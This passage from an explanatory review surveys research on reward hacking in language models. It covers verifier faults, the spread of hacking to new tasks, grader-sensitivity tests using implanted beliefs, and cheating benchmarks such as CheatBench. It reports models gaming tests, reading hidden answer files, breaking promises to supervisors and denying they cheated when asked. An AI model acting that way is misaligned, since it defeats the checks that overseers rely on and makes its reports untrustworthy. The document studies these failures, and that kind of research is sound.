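Ren and colleagues' main example of solution hacking is the problem of finding six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with the right product. This fully justified its answer, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors. Ren and colleagues object that the method only shows that the candidate fits, but in this problem no other candidate could fit. The model may still have skipped the technique the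 problem was designed to test.

Whether a search counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the examiner wanted to test. For a user who only needs the prime factors, a quick search followed by a conclusive check may be the best method. The trains example is clearer, because a list doesn't answer a prompt that asks for a rule.

The judge, a panel of three language models in which no model judged its own solutions, is also far from perfect. Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts on 300 solutions with those of experts with PhDs, one expert per solution. The panel agreed with the expert about 75 per cent of the time. A judge that never found a shortcut would have agreed about 65 per cent of the time, because the experts found shortcuts in 35 per cent of the solutions.

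The panel found 61 per cent of the shortcuts that the experts identified, and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are underestimates, but this depends on how common shortcuts are. If the true rate is p, these error rates imply that the panel will flag a share of

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

When the true rate p is 35 per cent, the estimate is about 32 per cent, which is slightly too low. When p is 10 per cent, the estimate is about 21 per cent, more than twice the true rate. Some of the lower estimates could therefore be too high.

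The calculation may exaggerate this problem, because the researchers deliberately included extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. When they corrected the earlier judge's results for its errors, the estimated shortcut rate rose in every subject. But the panel's error rates must vary with difficulty, since it flagged only 2.2 per cent of solutions to textbook problems. If the panel wrongly flags more sound solutions when the problems are harder, its errors account for some of the rise from textbook to HLE problems.

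Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages solution hacking, but they did not test this in training. Their results would also fit a simpler explanation, that models guess when they can't solve a problem. GPT-4.1, the weakest model, had the highest shortcut rate.

### Hard problems are not always unfamiliar

Both studies found more shortcuts on harder problems, but neither held difficulty constant while varying familiarity, so they don't test the claim that models revert to familiar patterns on unfamiliar problems. A train puzzle with many cars may be no less familiar than one with few. HLE questions are probably less familiar than textbook exercises, but they are also much harder.

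Some shortcuts may depend on the problem being familiar. Mang and colleagues use the term "Miracle Steps" for places where a solution jumps to the correct result without a valid derivation. To look for memorised answers, they had the small Qwen3 model answer each problem without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems whose solutions contained Miracle Steps, but for only 63 per cent of those where the model reached the right answer through other unsound reasoning.

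The researchers think memorisation from pretraining probably contributes to Miracle Steps. If they are right, the model recalled an answer it had seen before and attached it to a derivation that didn't lead to it. The evidence is only suggestive, because 64 guesses give a model many chances to hit the right answer and the sample contained only 21 Miracle Steps. Still, it shows why we can't tell from a shortcut alone whether a problem was far from the training data.

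Stronger models also reasoned unsoundly, but less often. On 32 questions that the Qwen3 model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them with unsound reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose these questions because they had caused problems for the small Qwen3 model, so unsound reasoning would probably be less common on ordinary questions.

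Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer can help. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score whole solutions against a separate marking guide for each problem. A Qwen3 model trained with this score as its reward produced 71 per cent fewer Miracle Steps than one rewarded for the answer alone. However, the scoring model is itself a reward model and could overrate derivations that only look careful.

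### Checking a verifier before training

Developers can look for faults in a verifier before they use it as a reward. The most important fault is a false positive, in which the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The false-positive rate is

wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers tested

To measure how often a verifier accepts wrong answers, developers need answers they already know are wrong. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a program generates them by altering answers in ways likely to cause verifier errors, a method called fuzzing. It might put the correct number in the working but a different one at the end, or write a function that passes the visible tests by returning stored outputs. Ray ran each answer through a loose verifier and a stricter one, and any answer that only the loose verifier accepted pointed to a possible fault.

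The loose maths verifier took the first number it found in the answer, and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring the model to mark its final answer cut this to 28. Rejecting answers that contradicted themselves made no further difference, and comparing numbers more precisely removed the remaining 28. Ray built these faults in deliberately, so the results illustrate how the method works but don't measure how often real verifiers fail. When Ray tested math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, it accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the correct number in the text but did not mark it as the final answer.

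An average false-positive rate can hide a systematic error. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that accepted any number within 0.01 per cent of the correct one. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 but accepted every one at 10,000 or above, because an error of one was then at most 0.01 per cent. Its average error rate on this test was 16 per cent, but a model that learned the pattern could be off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more and still earn full reward.

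Making a verifier stricter can cause it to reject correct answers. Xin also rewrote correct answers in ways that did not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of these rewrites. A useful audit therefore has to include both wrong answers and correct answers in unusual formats.

For programming tasks, the model's own attempts can show where a verifier is weak. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a small model before training and ran them against each task's original tests (about three) and a larger set (about a hundred). Zhang defined a task's "leakiness" as the share of programs that failed the larger set among those that passed the original tests. If 8 programs passed the original tests and 2 of those failed the larger set, the leakiness was 25 per cent.

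Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as the reward. The leakiness scores predicted quite well which tasks would reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. On tasks with any measured leakiness, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others. The larger set also had faults, and after a detailed review Zhang confirmed that only about 48 per cent of the failing programs were wrong.

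The leaky tests did little measurable harm. After 400 training steps, the model scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than a copy trained with the larger tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed at about 15 per cent, while in Helff and colleagues' experiment the gap kept growing. This is probably because listing the trains works on every puzzle, whereas each leaky programming task let different mistakes through, so the model had no single trick to learn. Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give a different result.

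A verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict how much harm it will do. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and still did the sum, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Final accuracy was 64.3 per cent with "Certainly", 0.6 per cent with "python" and 85.6 per cent with an accurate verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

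The "python" verifier could look safe before training because the model seldom used the word then. Developers therefore need to ask which wrong answers a verifier accepts and whether the model could learn to produce them regularly. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the two rewards were nearly equal for the first 250 steps, so an audit of the starting model's answers would probably have missed the problem. Repeating the renaming test during training would have shown the gap as soon as it appeared.

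## Whether reward hacking learned on some tasks appears on new ones

Helff and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same kind of puzzle, so their experiment doesn't show how it would behave on a different kind of task. Reward hacking could appear on a new task in two ways. The model may carry over a habit, such as agreeing with the user, because the new task resembles one where the habit earned a high reward. Or it may have become reward-seeking, and so try to work out what the new grader rewards. A habit should carry over only to the extent that the tasks are similar, while reward-seeking could appear on any task the model expects to be graded.

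### Hacking on held-out tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first study of this question in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, and wrote eight sets of multiple-choice tasks on which a dishonest or unhelpful answer could earn more reward than a good one. They used four sets for training. Two rewarded the model for agreeing with the user on matters of opinion or fact. A third rewarded it for repeating a person's mistaken view of events, and the fourth showed how many points the grader expected to give each option.

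The other four sets, kept for testing, offered more serious ways to cheat. In one, the model chose between two programs for the area of a rectangle and was told that only three test cases would decide its score. One test case wrongly gave the area of a 10 by 20 rectangle as 0. The correct program returns 200 and fails, while the other returns stored answers and passes. In another set, the model sorted a user's emails and had to decide whether to show her a complaint that her AI assistant was deleting messages.

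The researchers trained the model by expert iteration. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they finetuned it on the one with the highest reward. They repeated this 15 times, using 100 prompts from each training set in every round. The model could reason in a scratchpad before answering, and this reasoning did not count toward the reward. On the test sets, hacking became 2.6 times as common on average. It rose by 19 percentage points on choosing programs but only 1 point on sorting emails. In its scratchpad, the model also referred more often to what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer.

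This could be the start of reward-seeking, but the programming task is weak evidence for it. Its prompt stated that the test cases alone would decide the score, so a model that picked the stored answers may just have been following instructions.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3.5 on answers written by GPT-4, which they had prompted either to seek approval or to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on approval-seeking answers hacked on new tasks 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best comparison model. Training on the helpful, honest and harmless answers also increased hacking in most settings, perhaps because finetuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards. The 2.6-fold increase is relative only to the same model before training, so part of it may have the same cause.

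In a further experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on 500 of its own answers, all of which agreed with an opinion the user had stated. The model then reward hacked more on every other set of tasks except those involving programs and emails, which were the least like the training questions. On versions of the tasks where the good answer earned the most reward, it scored lower than a model finetuned on unfiltered answers. It seems to have learned a habit of agreeing, since a model that was good at seeking reward would have chosen the good answer on those versions.

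At least half the training prompts in these experiments were hackable, far more than in ordinary training, and the hacks were easy to find. One of the researchers told a reader that their only completed experiment on GPT-4, which put examples of hacking in the prompt, gave similar results. They remained very uncertain about how much this kind of transfer would matter in practice.

### From harmless hacks to misaligned behaviour

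Training on one narrow fault sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The 2025 paper *School of Reward Hacks* (summarised in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*) tested whether harmless reward hacking can have this effect by finetuning language models on demonstrations of it across diverse tasks. The models then hacked in ways the demonstrations had not covered, and in some cases they also became misaligned. This training involved no reward, so the result shows only that hacking can spread once a model has learned it.

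One of the researchers added that, on some questions, the finetuned models were worse than the original model at avoiding a behaviour when told that the reward model would punish it. The effect varied a lot with the wording of the question. A reward-seeking model should avoid punished behaviour as readily as it pursues rewarded behaviour, so these models had apparently learned something narrower, such as doing more of whatever the prompt mentions alongside reward.

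*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) extends the question to reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that training on overt hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The 2026 paper's explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. If so, asking the model during training for the behaviour that is rewarded should help. Inoculation prompting does this and partly reduces the problem, but it can still leave undesirable behaviour in new situations.

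Whether reward hacking appears also depends on the kind of test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that follows simple rules about pleasing users in ordinary chat, but reasons explicitly about graders in agentic tasks, where it takes actions over many steps. Agentic tasks are more like reinforcement learning environments, so they are more likely to bring out what the model learned there. Such a model's good behaviour in conversation would be weak evidence about how it behaves when editing code.

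### Habits learned in small text worlds

Small artificial environments make it easier to see how reward hacking develops. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine simple games from 2017, the AI Safety Gridworlds, into text that a language model can read. The agent moves around a grid of symbols. In some of the games, the visible reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

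In the Absent Supervisor game, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that lowers the visible reward only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score includes the penalty either way. Four large models played with no training on these games and no description of their aims, and all four took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 28.1 but a hidden score of 13.4. This gap looks more like the result of a habit of taking the shortest path than of reward seeking, because a reward-seeking model that understood the game would have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present.

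In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score depends on progress around the track. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells. This was hardly a successful hack, because its visible reward was only 9.4 and its hidden score was 12.7. The models did poorly partly because they didn't know the aim. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, about half the maximum.

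They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. In Boat Race, the models learned to step on and off one arrow tile, which earned the two largest a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. These two models had done badly on both measures before training, so training caused the gap. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the use of the unsafe route but did not prevent it.

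Training worked much better on a game called Distributional Shift, in which obstacles move between training and testing. The models scored very poorly before training and well after it, and their validation scores stayed close to their training scores. In this game the reward matched the designers' aim, and the models learned to earn it through a skill that carried over.

The reward was also accurate in Island Navigation, but most of the models learned to head for the water around the island. They may have confused the water with the goal because reaching either one ends the episode. Every step costs a point, so a short episode that ended in the water scored better than a long one spent wandering, and training reinforced the mistake. In one of the three runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, the model learned to reach the goal almost every time.

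Çağatan and Zhao trained and tested models on each game separately, so they can't say whether a model that hacks Boat Race would hack anything else. Their results do show that a model can learn a harmful habit under either kind of reward when it settles on the first strategy that beats its other attempts.

### Early goals that survive later training

A model's behaviour on a new task may come from an early stage of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with agents much simpler than language models. These were small networks that are given an image of a maze and learn to reach an object in it, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. They tested all 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had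 not appeared in training.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature.

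Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal changes those values until the goal's total reaches a fixed level V. If every feature is equally easy to learn and none affects another, each of the goal's n features gains

(V − current value of the goal) / n

Suppose V is 2 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent next trains on a red ring, the ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so red and ring gain only 0.5 each. The red ring is now worth 2 and the red cross 2.5. If the agent then chooses between them, it should pick the red cross, its old goal, about 62 per cent of the time, since 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62.

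The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, and did so better than the alternatives they tried. A version that used only the latest stage did worse. But one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order generally mattered less than in the example above.

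The agents in the maze experiments always received an accurate reward, and each training sequence was run only once. The experiments didn't test whether a language model that learns to hack early on keeps the habit after later training on honest tasks, but they make it plausible by analogy, particularly if the later tasks reward some of the same behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

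The simplest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one case, a user asked a late version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and the prompt also contained a stray block of data stating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such statements as a test. GPT-5.5 did so with a prompt in which the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, and it wrote the code in the user's style. A model may follow the user's preference because it thinks the real grader will reward loyalty to the user.

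Højmark and colleagues, a group from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through finetuning. Their method, Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, works as follows:

1. Choose two behaviours that exclude each other and have no right answer. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and another party prefers loops. The other party may be users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.
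3. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents for each party, such as news articles and internal memos, that treat these preferences as fact.
4. Finetune one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is

rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops

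If one copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

The documents include a second party whose preferences oppose the grader's because a model can apply what it learns about one party to another. In early trials without a second party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree, and started using them. When the preferences are opposed, a model can't satisfy both parties at once. The documents also avoid describing AI models that follow the grader, since a model might simply imitate them.

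To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, though, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had shifted it towards users, but not enough to reverse that preference. A change in the gap is therefore easier to interpret than its size in a single model.

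### Sensitivity to the grader during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. This training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They needed 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions for each pair.

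Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, which is good evidence that later checkpoints did not simply absorb all documents better. The rise was strong on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on a set of ethical dilemmas and on a more realistic set of programming exercises.

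A second experiment tested honesty instead of style choices. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which the researchers use for their averages because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to fall or rise further.

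| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Finetuning the late checkpoint on documents describing a grader that rewards completion left its rate of broken promises roughly unchanged, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty reduced the rate to nearly zero. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. On a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one to the choice of documents.

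The documents described situations much like the promise task, so the model had to generalize only a little from what it read. The experiment is therefore better evidence that honesty can depend on the expected reward than that this dependence extends to very different situations.

### Models trained to hack

If hacking on some tasks makes a model reward-seeking more generally, training it to hack should raise its grader gap even for choices unrelated to cheating. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to hack. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. They note that the difference between the models matches Redwood's view of how strongly each had learned to hack.

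These figures measure a style choice, not how often the models cheat. They are better evidence of transfer because a habit of tampering with tests would not by itself lead a model to adopt the loop style the grader supposedly favors. The training seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more sensitive to what graders favor. The much smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model or on how it learned to hack.

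### Limits of the belief test

The method works only if the model absorbs the documents and recalls them during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some environments, which may explain the weaker trend on two of their task sets. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favours one party. They considered several other explanations for the trend, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and judged none of them adequate.

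More capable models may also recognize that the documents are false. In the comments on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers expected that false documents might stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world. The researcher also thought developers could probably train current models to notice implanted beliefs.

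A commenter on the same post pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and that such training might have strengthened the developer's side. A strict policy on quotation marks is also an odd thing to attribute to OpenAI's leadership, and a model may discount it. These objections mostly concern the size of the gap and explain its growth less well, since every checkpoint lacked safety training and was shown the same odd policies.

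The commenter also quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Suppressing the model's internal representations of grading reduced some behaviours that graders reward, mainly habits of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour. A finished model may therefore be sensitive to a grader, but with fairly superficial effects.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is too narrow a category. A model might instead seek reinforcement for each individual action, or seek deployment regardless of its reward. In the belief test, a model seeking deployment could appear loyal by siding with OpenAI's leadership, but it would behave well only as long as that helped it get deployed.

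### Telling a habit from reward-seeking

Researchers can also distinguish a transferred habit from reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about the grader. For example, they could train the model to hack, then change its beliefs about the grader on an unfamiliar task that offers a similar hack.

| What the model learned | It believes the grader rewards the hack | It believes the grader penalises the hack |
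|---|---|---|
| A habit of hacking | Hacks | Hacks |
| Reward-seeking | Hacks | Does the task properly |

A real model may hack partly out of habit and partly in response to what it believes the grader rewards. If it hacked in 60 per cent of attempts under the first belief and 45 per cent under the second, the 15-point difference would measure its sensitivity to the grader. The remaining 45 per cent could be habit, or the model might not have absorbed the second belief. Researchers would need to check separately whether it had, for instance by asking the model what the grader rewards.

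Running the same test on a copy without the hacking training would show how much that training contributed. In Højmark and colleagues' results, the training added 53 of gpt-oss-120b's 86 points and 13 of Kimi K2.5's 15. Their experiment has nearly all the necessary parts, but it measured coding style, so it doesn't show how much the two models would still hack if they believed that hacking loses reward.

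The transfer experiments on GPT-3.5 measured hacking on new tasks but never changed the model's beliefs about its grader. *School of Reward Hacks* came closer to doing so with its questions about punished behaviour, and the models' poor results on some of them suggest that they hacked out of habit. However, the prompts stated the punishment, so a more capable model might have recognised the questions as a test.

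## Measuring and detecting reward hacking in released models

Researchers usually measure reward hacking in a released model by giving it tasks it could cheat on and counting how often it cheats. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found o3 reward hacking in about 1 to 2 per cent of test cases before its release in 2025. In one timed task, o3 replaced the timing functions with code that reported very short times. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that such models understand what users want, citing as evidence that they disavow cheating when asked about it.

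Some later tests found higher rates. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out, because models often didn't admit it when the institute questioned them afterwards. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

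### Ten ways to cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, compared nine agents on a much wider range of work. An agent here is a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Each test has three parts: a task that implies the work should be done honestly, a clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a definition of what counts as cheating.

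In one test, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken. The prompt describes a tournament in which players use visual clues and geographic knowledge. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent is cheating if it tries to read the file, even if it later reports doing so, but not if it only notices the pointer.

The table shows the ten categories, the main form of cheating in each and the rates for three agents.

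| Category | Main form of cheating | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | Reading a planted proof | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| Image tasks | Reading the stored answer | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Creative writing | Reading another candidate's piece | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Drawing | Reading the hidden marking guide | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Menial computation | Using code or an answer key | 10% | 100% | 100% |
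| Biology | Reading a colleague's protein designs | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Knowledge work | Reading a competitor's work | 0% | 55% | 40% |
| Board games | Asking a game engine for moves | 0% | 25% | 93% |
| Sycophancy | Moving an estimate towards the user's view | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| Software engineering | Looking for the existing fix | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | | 11% | 47% | 75% |

The other six agents' averages were 39 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3, 46 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 70 per cent for Kimi K3, 72 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, 75 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 78 per cent for Grok 4.7.

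These averages combine different kinds of measurement. The sycophancy score measures how far a model's estimate moves towards certainty when the user says an event is likely, rather than a share of runs. A model that moves from 60 to 70 per cent has gone a quarter of the way to certainty, so it scores 25 per cent. The software score counts a task if the agent cheated on any recorded attempt. A single category can also dominate the average, and mathematics accounts for more than half of Claude Opus 5.5's 11 per cent.

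In several categories, honest work can't succeed. The drawing leaderboard always ranks the agent sixth, and the protein checker accepts only designs that the researchers planted, so the rates in these categories measure what agents do when honest work keeps failing. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and found a colleague's files. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them because that would misrepresent its abilities, but opened one in its next action.

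Some definitions of cheating are strict. One image task is to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, and the prompt forbids computing with code. Cropping the picture to see it better counts as cheating, just as reading the answer file does. Six of the nine agents scored 100 per cent on this task, but that doesn't mean all six read the answer file every time.

### How wording and software change the rate

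Most of the prompts imply that the agent should work honestly but don't list everything it mustn't do. Phan and colleagues argue that users rarely list every prohibition, and that including an explicit prohibition would make the test partly a measure of instruction following. They also tried adding one of two reminders to the prompts. One told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, and the other said only "Don't cheat!" The table gives the average scores.

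| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| Do your own work | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| Don't cheat | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

The effect of telling a model to do its own work appears to depend on the model. GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating when given this instruction, so it could evidently recognise what the tests counted as cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more, mainly because its rate on knowledge work rose from 40 to 100 per cent. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, says that such instructions can sometimes manage cheating effectively.

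Changing one sentence of a prompt can affect how often a model exploits a test, even if the sentence doesn't mention honesty. In a chess test designed by another researcher, the stated aim was to measure whether the agent could beat the best chess algorithms. No language model can do that on its own, so an agent might reasonably wonder what the user wanted. Phan and colleagues changed the stated aim to measuring chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's use of a chess engine fell from 90 to 15 per cent of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 per cent to zero.

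The harness can matter just as much. Phan and colleagues tested six models in their developers' own harnesses and in a general one, Terminus-2. Excluding sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6 per cent in its developer's harness to 96.6 per cent in Terminus-2. GPT-6 Astra's average changed little, from 51.7 to 49.2 per cent, though its rate rose sharply in some categories and fell in others.

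Agents cheated in 74.6 per cent of runs in which they expressed suspicion that their honesty was being tested, and in 62.3 per cent of the other runs. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that searches its surroundings thoroughly is more likely both to find the planted clue and to wonder why it is there.

This might also explain why newer models cheat more in this benchmark. Phan and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they found. The difference varies greatly by developer. On locating photographs, creative writing, protein design and knowledge work, the average rate rose from roughly 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 56 per cent for GPT-5 to 61 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an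 overview by the AI safety institute MIRI, similarly finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often, although their hacks are more sophisticated.

### Why Gray Swan's ranking differs

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates are much lower for some developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which both draw on TechCrunch's reporting.

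| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 1.1% |

The two rankings differ less than they seem to. Of the three models in both columns, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least by a wide margin, and only the order of Gemini and Grok changes. OpenAI is in the middle of one ranking and at the top of the other, but with different models, because GPT-6.2 came out after CheatBench.

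A better model may explain part of OpenAI's improvement, but probably not all of it. OpenAI says in its system card, the safety report on the two models, that they performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agents (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If so, much of the fall from 47 per cent to 0.8 per cent must come from differences between the tests. But OpenAI's evaluations may not resemble CheatBench, so this comparison is indirect.

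The tests probably differ in how strongly they encourage cheating. CheatBench includes tasks on which honest work always fails, while Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary. The prompts probably also differ in how clearly they rule out cheating. A two-word reminder cut GPT-6 Astra's CheatBench average to 2.8 per cent, so clearer instructions alone could account for much of the gap. Task length may matter too, because longer jobs give an agent more chances to take a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains to approximate such jobs.

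Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to compare the items with CheatBench's. The average also hides variation between scenarios. A rate of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated in 20 per cent of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24.

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Its low cheating rate could therefore make it seem more honest than it is in ordinary use. However, the CheatBench result on suspicion gives no reason to think awareness alone would have stopped it from cheating.

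Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. The same limit applies to Gray Swan's tracker, so both are more useful for finding models that cheat often than for certifying that a model is honest.

### What cheating does to a capability estimate

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if we leave out the cheated tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other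 two.

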